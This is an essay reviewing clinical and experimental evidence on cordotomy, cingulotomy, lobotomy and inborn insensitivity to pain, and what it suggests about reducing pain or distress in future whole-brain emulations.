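# Cingulotomy and the relief of distress: what it suggests for the welfare of emulated brains

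## Pain, its unpleasantness, and the proposal for emulated brains

Anterior cingulotomy is a brain operation in which a surgeon destroys a small volume of the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a strip of cortex on the inner face of each hemisphere, along with some of the white matter beneath it. Surgeons usually treat both sides. According to *The cingulum*, a review of the surgical literature by Kollenburg, Arnts and colleagues (2024), surgeons introduced the operation in 1948 for psychiatric illness and later used it for otherwise untreatable pain. Many of the pain patients reported that they could still feel the pain but that it bothered them less.

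Their account bears on how to treat pain in emulated brains, which do not exist yet. Engineers may one day copy a human brain into software in such detail that the copy behaves as the original would. If the copy can feel, it can presumably feel pain, and the people who run it could alter it in ways that no surgeon can alter a patient. They might stop injury signals before they reach the parts of the brain that make pain unpleasant. Or they might leave the signals alone and weaken a region on which several kinds of distress may depend, which is roughly what cingulotomy does. The evidence on which would be better for the copy, and what drawbacks each would have, comes from patients, animals and philosophical argument. The answer depends on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about pain.

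### Nociception, pain and suffering

Nociception is the detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage. This process in the nerves can occur without anyone feeling anything. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* gives an example of nociception without pain, in which the heart rate and blood pressure of a patient under general anaesthesia rise during surgery. Pain can also occur without nociception. After a stroke, for example, some people have pain caused by the damage to the brain itself.

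Since 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ..." Its 1979 definition referred to experiences "described in terms of such damage", which critics thought tied pain to speech. In *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) recount how a task force changed the wording to also cover newborns, people with severe disabilities and animals. The task force consulted the philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, who objected that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how an observer can tell. They proposed defining pain by its similarity, as a conscious experience, to what tissue damage typically causes.

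The task force had humans and animals in mind, not software, but the word "resembling" in its definition means that a being without tissue could in principle feel pain. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that the definition prescribes a link with tissue damage and then permits exceptions to it.

The word "unpleasant" matters more for cingulotomy. A note to the 1979 definition excluded sensations that resemble pain, such as pricking, but are not unpleasant. The 2020 notes omit that sentence, but unpleasantness remains part of the definition. On a strict reading, then, a patient who says that the pain is still there but no longer bothers him at all is not in pain. This is hard to reconcile with another of the 2020 notes, under which clinicians should respect a person's report of an experience as pain.

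Researchers avoid this difficulty by dividing pain into components. Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey proposed the standard division in 1968. The sensory-discriminative dimension covers the pain's location, quality and intensity. The motivational-affective dimension covers how bad the pain feels and the urge to escape it. The cognitive-evaluative dimension covers what the person believes about the pain and how past experience affects it. Researchers still use this scheme. For example, *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* (De Pascalis, 2026) starts from the same three components.

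The two quantities from this scheme that matter most here are pain intensity, which is how strong a pain feels, and pain unpleasantness, or pain affect, which is how bad it feels at the moment. Experimenters measure them by asking for two separate ratings. As a technical term, "unpleasant" covers everything up to agony, though some critics of the IASP definition have said that the word trivialises severe pain. Price (2000), in *Psychological and neural mechanisms of the affective dimension of pain*, distinguishes a further layer, secondary affect, which consists of emotions about what the pain implies for the future, such as a cancer patient's dread that a new ache means a new tumour. Price describes the layers as interacting in series, from intensity to unpleasantness to secondary affect.

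Suffering is broader than any of these. It is any experience that is bad for the one who has it, whether or not it includes pain, so grief, panic and nausea all count. If a pain could be in no way bad for the person who felt it, it would not be suffering.

### From nerve ending to cortex

When a hand touches a hot pan, the heat activates nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damaging heat, cold or pressure. Their signals travel along thin Aδ fibres, which are lightly insulated with myelin, and thin C fibres, which have no myelin and conduct more slowly. Both enter the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter, and excite other neurons there. Some of those neurons excite motor neurons, which make the muscles pull the hand away, or neurons that raise the heart rate and blood pressure. None of this requires the brain, so a withdrawal reflex is poor evidence that anyone is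 in pain.

Other neurons in the cord send their fibres upward, most after crossing to the opposite side. Many end in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Miltner, Franz and Naumann (2024), in *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, describe the main places the signal goes from there. The primary and secondary somatosensory cortices (S1 and S2) process the pain's location and intensity. The insula, a patch of cortex folded into the side of the brain, and the ACC are the leading candidates for processing its affective side. The amygdala, better known for its role in fear, contributes to the emotional evaluation. Other connections help prepare an escape response, and others reach the brainstem, where descending pathways begin that can strengthen or weaken the signals coming up the cord.

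According to Price, some spinal pathways reach limbic structures (the brain's emotional circuitry) and the inner part of the thalamus directly. Others go through the somatosensory cortex first and then to the limbic regions, picking up context and memory on the way. Both routes converge on the ACC and on structures below the cortex. A block in the spinal cord can therefore interrupt both, while a block at the somatosensory cortex would leave the direct route open.

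The division of labour between brain regions is less tidy than such a map suggests. In *Pain perception*, Bushnell, Duncan and colleagues (1999) point out that brain imaging does not consistently show S1 responding to pain, and they call its role controversial. Most of the regions that respond to pain also respond to anything new, as Miltner and colleagues note, so activity in the ACC does not directly measure how much someone hurts.

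### Where the anterior cingulate lies

The cingulate cortex curves around the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. The ACC is the front part of the cingulate cortex. The cingulum bundle, a tract of white matter that links the cingulate with other parts of the brain, runs beneath the cortex along the same curve. A cingulotomy damages both the cortex and the bundle, and Kollenburg and colleagues add that it probably also damages fibres that cross the bundle on their way elsewhere. When a patient's pain becomes less bothersome after the operation, the reason may be either the loss of cingulate cortex or the loss of a connection between two other parts of the brain.

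The name "anterior cingulate" is ambiguous. Many anatomists now use it only for the cortex around and below the front bend of the corpus callosum, and call the region further back, above the callosum, midcingulate. Older papers and most surgeons call both regions anterior cingulate. Even the same researchers can use both names for one site. Marie-Elisabeth Faymonville and colleagues attributed the effect of hypnosis on pain to the anterior cingulate in one brain-imaging study, then called that site midcingulate in a later study of its connections with the rest of the brain. The distinction matters because the two regions respond differently. *Neural circuitry underlying pain* describes an experiment in which painful heat activated the midcingulate, while expecting pain with certainty activated a separate site further forward.

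Surgeons have also aimed at different spots. They measure from the tip of the frontal horn, the foremost part of the fluid-filled ventricle inside each hemisphere. In the operations that Kollenburg and colleagues tabulate, the average target lies from 17.5 to 37.5 millimetres behind that tip, though recent teams mostly stay between 20 and 24. A two-centimetre range is large for a structure the size of the ACC, so results reported for "the ACC" may not apply across papers.

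### The hypnosis experiment of 1997

In ordinary pain, intensity and unpleasantness rise and fall together, so a brain scan cannot show which of the two a region's activity tracks. Pierre Rainville and colleagues published a way to separate them in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997).

They used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow as a proxy for neural activity, to scan eight volunteers who responded strongly to hypnosis. During each scan, a volunteer kept the left hand in water at either a neutral 35 °C or a painful 47 °C. *Cerebral mechanisms of hypnotic induction and suggestion* (1999), a later analysis of the same scans, gives these temperatures. The team scanned the volunteers at rest, then under hypnosis alone, and then under hypnosis with suggestions that the hot water would feel more or less unpleasant. The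 suggestions concerned the unpleasantness of the sensation, not its intensity, and the volunteers rated both after each scan.

Hypnotic suggestions changed how unpleasant subjects rated the pain, in the direction suggested, but not how intense they rated it. Rainville (1998), in *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation and Pain Affect*, reports that pain raised blood flow in the ACC more after suggestions of high unpleasantness than of low unpleasantness, and that blood flow there correlated with unpleasantness ratings. S1 responded to the hot water under both suggestions, with slightly but not significantly higher activity when the water felt less unpleasant. The insula also responded, with no difference between the two conditions.

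A companion study with ten participants reversed the design. Hofbauer and colleagues, in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, used suggestions about the strength of the sensation, and this time the clear change was in S1. They called the pair of results a double dissociation. The brain scans roughly fit that description, but the ratings showed a dissociation in only one direction. Unpleasantness could change without a change in intensity, but volunteers who felt a weaker pain also found it less unpleasant. This is what one would expect if intensity feeds into unpleasantness, as in Price's account.

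Eight people chosen for their hypnotisability are a small and unusual sample, and hypnotised volunteers may report what they think the experimenter wants. The change in blood flow makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The larger limitation is that PET shows only a correlation. The ACC may produce unpleasantness or react to unpleasantness that arises elsewhere, and Rainville claimed only a "partial segregation" of the regions involved. Testing whether pain stops being unpleasant without the ACC requires studying people who have lost it.

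### Emulated brains

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. How much detail that takes is an open question. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, define emulations as systems that mirror the brain's causal structure "to a selected level of detail". The level matters here because a coarse emulation might behave convincingly but contain nothing that corresponds closely to the cingulum bundle.

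Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal. The launch post, *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, divides the work into recording a brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and building a digital model from the two. The bottleneck is a lack of data. According to the key findings of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no one had yet recorded the full brain of any organism at the resolution of single neurons.

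The nematode worm has just 302 neurons, yet Bradley and Saad report that simulations of its whole brain have only recently begun to work, imperfectly and for a few behaviours. According to the 2025 report, faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and bees, are increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars at most. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. Even a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would be daunting to emulate. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain's wiring would cost $200–300 million, and that having people check the traced connections would add $7–21 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

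Whether an emulation would feel anything is a separate dispute. Bradley and Saad assume that a system merits moral consideration once there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests. By that standard, an emulation's possible pain becomes a moral question well before anyone can prove that it is conscious. Several writers have proposed ways to protect emulations from pain, and most of these fall under one of two strategies.

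### Sensory cut and hub intervention

A sensory cut stops nociceptive signals before they reach the regions that make pain unpleasant. The operators of an emulation could do this by giving the simulated body no nociceptors, silencing the emulated fibres that enter the spinal cord, or blocking the pathways from the cord to the brain. The rest of the emulated brain, including the ACC, would stay as it was. The emulation would feel neither the intensity nor the unpleasantness of a burn, because no signal from the burn would reach its brain. It could still feel grief or fear, and it could still have pain that begins inside the brain, as happens after some strokes. The nearest human cases are patients whose surgeons have cut the pain pathways in the spinal cord, and people who have felt no pain since birth.

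A hub intervention leaves the sensory pathways intact and weakens a region or network hypothesised to make many kinds of distress unpleasant. The anterior cingulate cortex is the usual candidate, though researchers dispute whether such a hub exists. The emulation would still register that its hand was burning, where, and how strongly, but the burn would feel less bad. If the hypothesis is right, panic, grief and other distress unrelated to injury would also feel less bad. Surgeons can only destroy tissue at this site, and they damage passing fibres in the process. The operators of an emulation could gradually reduce the activity of chosen neurons, spare those fibres, and reverse the change later. The nearest human cases are cingulotomy patients and people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition after brain damage in which a person recognises pain but does not react to it as bad or threatening.

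## Cutting the sensory route: cordotomy and inborn insensitivity to pain

For more than a century, surgeons have cut pain pathways in the spinal cord, an operation called cordotomy. Most of the human evidence on what cutting the sensory route achieves comes from cordotomy patients and people born unable to feel pain. A hub intervention would have to improve on those results.

### The operation

In a cordotomy, the surgeon destroys part of the anterolateral quadrant, the front and outer part of one half of the spinal cord. Allam, Larkin and colleagues (2025), in *The human spinothalamic tract*, trace the idea to a patient of the neurologist William Spiller. The patient had tuberculous growths in this part of the cord on both sides and felt neither pain nor temperature below them. Spiller persuaded the surgeon Edward Martin to cut the same region in another patient, and they published the result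 in 1912.

Early surgeons opened the spine to make the cut. Most operators now pass a needle through the side of the neck, between the first and second vertebrae, while the patient is awake. They slide an electrode through the needle, guided by X-ray or CT. They then use a weak current to check that the electrode's tip is in the right tract and clear of the fibres that control movement, and heat the tip to destroy the tissue around it. They treat the side of the cord opposite the pain, because pain fibres cross the cord soon after they enter it.

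The main target of cordotomy is the spinothalamic tract, which runs from the dorsal horn to the thalamus. *History of Spinal Cord "Pain" Pathways Including the Pathways Not Taken* (Basbaum, 2022) lists other pathways in the same quadrant that end in the brainstem, including one that supplies limbic regions involved in the affective side of pain. A successful cordotomy therefore removes both the intensity and the unpleasantness of the pain.

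Cordotomy removes the sense of temperature and itch along with pain. Patients can still feel touch, vibration and the position of their limbs, because the dorsal columns at the back of the cord carry enough of that information. Pain and temperature fibres lie close together but are at least partly separate. In *Somatotopy and Organization of Spinothalamic Tracts in the Human Cervical Spinal Cord* (2019), cordotomy had a lasting effect on sharp pain but only a temporary one on heat pain.

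Some slow nerve fibres in hairy skin respond best to stroking at about 3 centimetres per second, the speed of a caress. Many researchers thought that their signals went up the spinal cord with pain signals, so cordotomy might be expected to spoil pleasant touch too. Marshall, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Spinal signalling of C-fiber mediated pleasant touch in humans*, tested this on 19 cancer patients before and after the operation. It abolished itch on the side of the body where the patients had had pain, and most of them could no longer feel heat or cold there. Yet they found gentle brushing as pleasant as before, and still preferred the caressing speed to strokes ten times faster or slower. Sandpaper, which they had disliked, now felt less rough, and they described it in more positive than negative terms.

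So the cut removed some of the unpleasantness of touch but spared the pleasure. This may hold only for people who grew up with intact nerves. Marshall and colleagues point out that their patients could have learned over a lifetime which kinds of touch are pleasant, and that people born without the slow fibres lack the usual preference for being stroked at the speed of a caress.

### How much pain it relieves

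Viswanathan, Vedantam and colleagues (2019), in *Minimally Invasive Cordotomy for Refractory Cancer Pain*, report a randomised trial with 16 patients. All had cancer pain on one side of the body that still measured at least 4 out of 10 after more than three palliative care evaluations. The team assigned seven to cordotomy and nine to continued palliative care, and counted a one-third drop in pain intensity after a week as success. Six of the seven cordotomy patients and none of the other nine met that criterion. Median pain in the cordotomy group fell from 7 to 1. Seven of the nine palliative care patients then chose to have the operation, and all seven improved, with median pain falling from 8 to 0.

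Sixteen patients is a small sample, but if the operation had made no difference, all six who improved would land in the cordotomy group by chance only about once in 1,100 random draws. A placebo effect is harder to exclude, because the trial was open-label (Veeva, *Cordotomy for refractory cancer pain*). A research grant summarised by Grantome proposed a comparison with sham surgery for this reason. M.D. Anderson Cancer Center has a cordotomy trial of 27 patients under way, which Tundra Space's *Cordotomy in Reducing Pain in Patients With Advanced Cancer* lists for completion in December 2028. Expectation alone would not easily explain why the patients Marshall and colleagues tested also lost their sense of itch and temperature, but it could still account for part of the drop in pain ratings.

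Larger groups without a control arm show similar relief. Poolman, Makin and colleagues (2020), in *Percutaneous cervical cordotomy for cancer-related pain*, analysed a UK register of 159 patients. Average pain fell from 6 to 2 out of 10 and worst pain from 9 to 3. Six patients had adverse events. The register also recorded anxiety and depression scores, which improved or held steady. This is consistent with cordotomy relieving pain without affecting the capacity for other distress, but it is weak evidence because the median follow-up was nine days and half of the patients died within about six weeks.

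Palliative care doctors use the term "total pain" for bodily pain together with the emotional, social and spiritual distress of an illness. De La Cruz, Reddy and Bruera (2015), in *A palliative care intervention for pain refractory to a percutaneous cordotomy*, describe a patient whose pain persisted after a cordotomy, and warn that procedures aimed at pain will not by themselves treat total pain. Cutting the sensory route in an emulation would have the same limit.

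### Why pain returns

The relief from cordotomy fades. *The present role of percutaneous cervical cordotomy* (2005) followed 43 terminally ill patients, whose mean pain score fell from 7.2 to 1.1 and then rose to 2.9 by the end of life. That is still a large benefit for someone with weeks to live. Patients who live longer do worse. In *Open Anterolateral Cordotomy for Cancer Pain*, Mazzucchi, Galieri and colleagues (2026) found adequate relief in 29 of 33 recent patients who had the open operation, but they also cite earlier figures in which relief was unsatisfactory for 13% of patients in the first three months and 53% after six to eighteen months. Basbaum cites a series of patients without cancer in which the rate of relief fell to 20% within a year, even though autopsies confirmed that the surgeons had cut in the right place. Doctors therefore generally reserve cordotomy for people they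 expect to live less than a year.

Some patients develop a new pain after cordotomy, often at the mirror-image spot on the other side of the body. Treister, Honigman and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Summation Predicts De Novo Contralateral Pain After Cordotomy*, followed 14 patients. All had less of their original pain after the operation, but four had new pain on the opposite side. Allam and colleagues put the rate of mirror pain at 33% to 73%, while Mazzucchi and colleagues found one case among 33. Mazzucchi's sample is small and comes partly from reports of one or two patients, so the true rate is uncertain.

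New pain can also arise in the region that has lost its input. Clinicians call this deafferentation pain, after the afferent nerves that carry signals inward. Basbaum notes that it can be worse than the pain that led to the operation. Some strokes in the thalamus, higher up the sensory route, also cause severe pain.

Part of the explanation is that the signals can reach the brain by another route. For his doctoral research, Basbaum cut through the left half of rats' spinal cords and, several segments lower down, through the right half. The rats could not move their limbs in response to a painful stimulus on a hind paw, but they still turned their heads to switch it off. He concluded that chains of short neurons, which cross from side to side, can carry the signal past both cuts. In his view, the spinothalamic tract and its neighbouring tracts are sufficient but not necessary to produce pain.

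Allam and colleagues describe a second proposed explanation, that the spinothalamic tract normally inhibits secondary pain pathways, which become active once the tract is cut. Treister's team favours a third, central sensitisation, in which neurons of the brain and spinal cord become over-responsive. Before surgery they measured temporal summation, the tendency of a repeated stimulus to hurt more each time. Patients with more of it were more likely to develop pain on the other side, with a correlation of 0.58. The sample of fourteen patients is too small to settle which explanation is right, and all three mechanisms could operate in the same person.

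The operators of an emulation could block all the alternative routes, which no surgeon can do safely. Lost inhibition and sensitisation would be harder to avoid, because a faithful emulation of the spinal cord and thalamus would react to missing input much as living tissue does. A sensory cut could therefore leave the emulation with pain that no injury had caused. The operators would have to watch for that pain and correct it inside the brain, because a cut further down would not relieve it.

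Other complications are less relevant to software, because the operators of an emulation could leave the fibres involved alone. Cutting both sides high in the neck can stop a patient breathing properly during sleep, and bilateral cuts often damage bladder control, because the fibres for these functions run beside those for pain. The danger to breathing also limits the human evidence. It gives surgeons a reason to treat only one side at neck level, so most cordotomy patients still feel pain normally in half of the body.

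### People born without pain

A few people are born with little or no ability to feel pain anywhere in the body, much as if the sensory route had been cut. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues traced one form of this condition, congenital insensitivity to pain, to mutations in the gene *SCN9A*. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes further mutations that replace or remove small pieces of the protein the gene encodes.

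That protein is Nav1.7, a sodium channel, which is a pore in the membrane of a nerve cell. The pore opens when the voltage across the membrane rises, letting in sodium ions that raise the voltage further and help the cell reach its firing threshold. Nociceptors contain a lot of Nav1.7. People who inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent have no working version of the channel, and their nociceptors fail to pass on signals of damage. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* reports more than 30 known variants and says it is unclear why nociceptors depend so heavily on Nav1.7.

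An overactive channel can have the same result. *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold* describes two unrelated patients with a mutation in another gene, *SCN11A*, that makes the channel Nav1.9 too active. The voltage in their nociceptors stays raised, which prevents the cells from firing.

People without working Nav1.7 often lack a sense of smell too. Their reflexes are normal, and so are their senses of touch, vibration and joint position. The first sign of the condition is often bite wounds on an infant's tongue and lips.

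Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, follow one woman with the condition into adulthood. As a child she had burns, minor fractures and injuries to her tongue and corneas. As an adult she gave birth after a painless labour, during which she presumably fractured her pelvis in several places. Nobody noticed the fractures for two months, and the doctors thought they became so severe because she had kept walking on them. Bleeding around the fractures had also pressed on a nerve root, and both her legs were weak.

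Four months after the birth, she began to report constant buzzing and electric shocks in her legs, and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. She still had these symptoms six years later. She said that her hip "hurt", sought help from a pain clinic, and rated the pain at up to 4 out of 10. Wheeler and colleagues accept her report, although someone who had never felt pain might mean something different by the word. They do so because the sensations bothered her enough to seek treatment, and because her symptoms and test results met the diagnostic criteria for pain caused by nerve damage. If they are right, a person born without working pain receptors can still have a brain able to produce pain.

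Her history also suggests that the method of blocking sensory signals matters. Her nociceptors had been unable to signal damage since birth, yet she had no such pain until an injury to her nerves in adulthood. Cordotomy patients can develop new pain within weeks or months of the cut. Silencing the nociceptors and leaving every later connection in place may therefore be safer than severing a tract. This inference rests on one case, and her nervous system had developed without the signals, whereas an emulation copied from an ordinary adult would lose signals that its brain had grown up with.

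Much less is known about anxiety, grief and other distress in people with the condition. Wheeler and colleagues tested their patient's senses in detail but report no measure of her mood. Clinical descriptions list the loss of pain and smell, but not any loss of fear or sadness. One would expect these emotions to survive, since the fault lies in nerves outside the brain. Brain scans suggest that people with the condition can even empathise with others in pain. But doctors looking for painless injuries could easily overlook a change in a patient's emotions. Even a careful survey would be hard to interpret, because the condition removes the fear of pain but adds the worry about injuries one cannot feel.

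### Drugs that block sodium channels

The *SCN9A* findings encouraged drug developers to look for painkillers that act on sodium channels in nociceptors. One such drug, suzetrigine, blocks Nav1.8, a relative of Nav1.7. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain in adults. Its manufacturer, Vertex, says it blocks pain signals in the peripheral nerves and does not act in the brain, so it interrupts the sensory route, though only partially and temporarily.

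In March 2026, Vertex published results from 99 patients who took suzetrigine around the time of plastic surgery. About 91% rated the treatment good or better, and about 91% needed no opioids afterwards. The study had no control group, and most patients also took paracetamol and ibuprofen, so it cannot show how much of the relief came from suzetrigine. Vertex compares this with earlier literature in which fewer than 10% of patients needed no opioids, but those patients had different surgeons and perhaps different operations.

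The drug shows that the sensory route can be blocked temporarily. Patients in the study took it for at most two weeks, after which their nociceptors could signal injury again. The operators of an emulation could likewise silence its nociceptors only when pain would serve no purpose.

### Which costs depend on having a vulnerable body

Insensitivity to pain leads to bitten tongues, burns and untreated fractures only in a body that can be injured. An emulation might have a simulated body that cannot be injured, or one that its operators can restore from a saved copy. Cutting the sensory route would then do it no harm of this kind. Nor would it lose any warning of damage to the emulated brain, because brain tissue has no nociceptors.

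An emulation controlling a robot would still need a way to protect it. Sensors could report damage without causing pain, but information alone may not be enough. Infants with congenital insensitivity bite their tongues even though their sense of touch is normal. They can presumably feel their teeth but lack the urge to stop. An adult who understood the danger could do better. Even so, the woman with the broken pelvis, who had lived with her condition for decades, still walked on the fractures because she had no sign that they were there.

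Other harms would remain even in an indestructible body. Deafferentation pain comes from the way neurons respond to missing input, so it could occur in an emulation with no tissue to injure. A crude cut could also stop the emulation from feeling the warmth of a bath, and a change to every Nav1.7 channel could remove its sense of smell. Finer targeting might avoid both losses, because pain and temperature fibres are partly separate.

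The effect on learning would depend on when the operators made the cut. A child with congenital insensitivity has to learn about danger without ever feeling pain, but an emulation copied from an adult would start with the caution its original had learned from years of burns and falls. It could use that caution to protect a robot body, or another person, without feeling any more pain.

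## Lobotomy and cingulotomy for intractable pain

Cordotomy does not suit every patient whose pain resists drugs, because the pain may be too widespread for a one-sided cut or may return after the operation. In the 1940s surgeons began offering some of these patients prefrontal lobotomy, which damaged the front of the brain rather than the pain pathways of the spinal cord. Cingulotomy, a smaller operation with a similar aim, later replaced it.

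### Lobotomy for pain

A prefrontal lobotomy severs white matter that connects the frontal lobes to the rest of the brain. Egas Moniz and Almeida Lima introduced the operation in Portugal in 1935 to treat mental illness. Doctors who followed up the early patients noticed that many of those with severe pain reacted to it less than before, as Howarth and Gardner recount in *Transorbital Leukotomy for the Pain of Malignant Disease*. Surgeons then began to operate for pain alone.

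Williams, in *Prefrontal Lobotomy for the Relief of Intractable Pain*, describes five such patients at the Cleveland Clinic in the late 1940s. One was a 58-year-old woman with cancer of the ear. The day after the operation she was apathetic and incontinent, and showed no concern about her illness. When asked directly, she said she had pain, but she did not ask for sedatives. Six weeks later she still spoke only when spoken to, and when asked directly she said she had no pain. Her daughter thought the operation had been worthwhile, although it had made her mother harder to nurse.

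The best result was in a 52-year-old woman with facial nerve pain, long-standing depression and a dependence on barbiturates. Two months after her lobotomy she said the pain was still there but did not trouble her. After a year and a half she no longer complained of pain, needed no sedatives and had gained 25 pounds, though she found it hard to concentrate for long. Williams suspected that her main problem had been psychological, so her case may be weak evidence about pain from a tumour.

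The fullest record concerns a 44-year-old man with a tumour that kept growing back on his pelvis. A cordotomy had eased the pain in his right leg, but an ache soon began on the left. He became addicted to painkillers, and in August 1947 he had a lobotomy. The next day he was calm, denied any pain and wet the bed without asking for a urinal. His wife described the following months in letters to the clinic. He could hold a conversation and reason well, but he might sit for half a day with his shaving kit in his hand before he went to the bathroom, and then stay there for three hours. For about three weeks he mentioned no pain. Then the pain came back, and he talked about it a great deal.

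Williams counted the operation as a moderate success. One of the doctors had told the patient's wife that the pain would not really bother him, but she thought it did, because he kept moving from chair to chair to get comfortable. By January 1948 he was drinking about three-quarters of a litre of whiskey a day, and she wrote that he was in pain most of the time. That same month, he told his own doctor that the pain was not at all severe.

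Pain relief is hard to judge in an apathetic patient. If he stops complaining, he may have no pain, he may have pain that does not bother him, or he may be as bothered as ever but lack the initiative to say so. Doctors at the time often judged relief by complaints and requests for drugs, and apathy reduces both.

Williams endorsed the view of the lobotomists James Watts and Walter Freeman that pain becomes bearable once the patient no longer connects it with disability and death. In Price's scheme, this would be a loss of secondary affect, and the pain could still feel just as bad in the moment. The man who moved from chair to chair fits that description. An emulation altered in the same way might stop worrying about its pain and still suffer from it.

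### From the frontal lobes to the cingulate

Because lobotomy could cause apathy and incontinence, surgeons tried to cut less. Some removed or undercut smaller areas of frontal cortex. Others reached the white matter through the roof of the eye socket, in a transorbital operation that took five to ten minutes. Howarth and Gardner performed the transorbital operation on 25 people in the last stages of cancer. They rated 11 results as good, five as fair and seven as poor, and two patients died. A fair result meant the patient still needed moderate sedation but had a better mental attitude. Howarth and Gardner reserved the operation for people with only a few months to live, partly because the effect might not last.

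The cingulate was a natural place to try a smaller lesion because James Papez had published an influential paper on its role in emotion in 1937. Kollenburg and colleagues date surgeons' interest in the region from then. The first operations on it were still major surgery. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* (McBenedict, Hauwanga and colleagues, 2024) reports that Le Beau's open cingulotomy of 1954 required general anaesthesia and was too demanding for people who were terminally ill or worn out by chronic pain.

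In stereotactic surgery, a frame fixed to the skull gives the surgeon coordinates for guiding a thin electrode through a small hole to a target deep in the brain. Eldon Foltz and Lowell White used this method for the pain operations they reported in 1962. The lesion was small enough that surgeons could hope to change a patient's response to pain without causing the general apathy that followed lobotomy.

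### How surgeons perform a cingulotomy

The surgeon first plans the target on a scan. Early teams had to find it indirectly, by filling the brain's ventricles with air or dye and taking X-rays, which was uncomfortable and sometimes caused complications. They often made a large lesion to be sure of hitting the cingulate. Modern teams can see the cingulate gyrus on MRI and usually choose a point 5 to 10 millimetres from the midline on each side, at the previously given distance behind the frontal horn.

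The surgeon then drills a small hole on each side of the skull and lowers an electrode to the target. The bare tip is usually 4 to 10 millimetres long. A radiofrequency current passes through the tip and heats the tissue around it until the cells die. Most teams since 2000 have held the tip at 80 °C for 60 to 90 seconds, according to Kollenburg and colleagues, whereas earlier teams mostly used 45 to 75 °C for 15 to 60 seconds. Many surgeons then pull the electrode back about a centimetre and heat the tissue again, which turns the lesion into a column. One team made a column 20 millimetres high and 8 to 10 millimetres wide on each side.

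Few teams have measured the lesions. The average total volume was 855 cubic millimetres in one series, and the average lesion was 1,440 cubic millimetres in another, so the operation destroys roughly one cubic centimetre. But the number of lesions ranges from one to five on each side. Kinfe (2025), in *The role of the cingulum in deep brain stimulation*, points out that teams also use different electrodes, temperatures and heating times, so the volume destroyed varies considerably.

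Nobody knows what lesion volume works best for pain. When surgeons operated again on patients whose first cingulotomy had failed, nine of the 17 with a reported result improved. Bigger lesions might help, or the second lesion might have hit a better spot. For depression, Steele and colleagues attribute successful reoperations to the lesion's extension toward the front of the brain, not its greater size.

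Besides heating the tissue with an electrode, surgeons have destroyed it with a laser or with a Gamma Knife, a machine that focuses many beams of radiation on one point without opening the skull.

### Foltz and White's sixteen patients

Foltz and White's 1962 paper, *Pain "Relief" by Frontal Cingulumotomy*, covers 16 patients, six with cancer and ten with pain from other causes. Eleven had lesions on both sides of the brain and five on one side only. Foltz and White followed them for between four days and seven years.

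The patients were not typical of people with severe pain. *Pain “Relief” by Frontal Cingulumotomy* (Woolie, 2021), a patient-forum discussion of the paper, describes several of them as having "psychogenic" pain, or physical pain with a strong emotional component. An operation that dampens emotion might help such people most.

Kollenburg and colleagues report that patients afterwards said the pain did not worry them or was "not particularly bothersome". The quotation marks around "relief" in the title of Foltz and White's 1962 paper suit these remarks. The patients still had pain, so it was not relief in the usual sense, but something about having the pain had improved. Foltz and White's 1968 title, *The role of rostral cingulumotomy in "pain" relief*, casts doubt on the word "pain" instead, which fits a strict reading of the IASP definition.

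Foltz and White graded each result, and reviewers usually count "good" and "excellent" as success. By that standard, Kollenburg and colleagues list success for four of the six cancer patients at one month. Of the patients without cancer, six of ten had success at three months and four of six at two years. McBenedict and colleagues, however, cite Foltz and White's paper for five good outcomes among the six cancer patients. This disagreement over one patient changes the success rate from 67% to 83%, so a series this small can settle little.

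Woolie notes that the surgeons who performed the operations also judged the results. Another forum member suggested that one woman may have stopped complaining because she feared more surgery. That is speculation, but the surgeon's grade cannot rule it out.

The 1968 paper covers 35 patients, probably including many of the original 16. Foltz and White rated the results good or excellent in nine of the 11 patients with cancer and 18 of the 24 without.

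### Later series

Most later series are also small. In 1974 Hurt and Ballantine reported on 68 patients, about half of them with cancer. Wilkinson and colleagues (1999) studied 23 people with chronic pain from causes other than cancer, most often inflammation around the spinal nerves or failed back surgery. They sent the patients questionnaires and compared the answers with clinical records covering eight years on average. Kollenburg and colleagues count 20 of the 23 as improved by at least 30% two or more years after the operation.

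Strauss and colleagues (2017) operated on 13 people with cancer pain. All 13 had immediate relief, and McBenedict and colleagues report that three bedridden patients began to walk. At one month, pain had fallen by at least half in eight of the 11 patients still in the study.

*Anterior Cingulotomy for the Treatment of Chronic Intractable Pain* (Sharim and Pouratian, 2016) combined 11 studies with 224 patients. The share of patients with significant relief was above 60% both after the operation and at one year. For cancer pain alone, McBenedict and colleagues cite success rates from 32% to 83% across studies.

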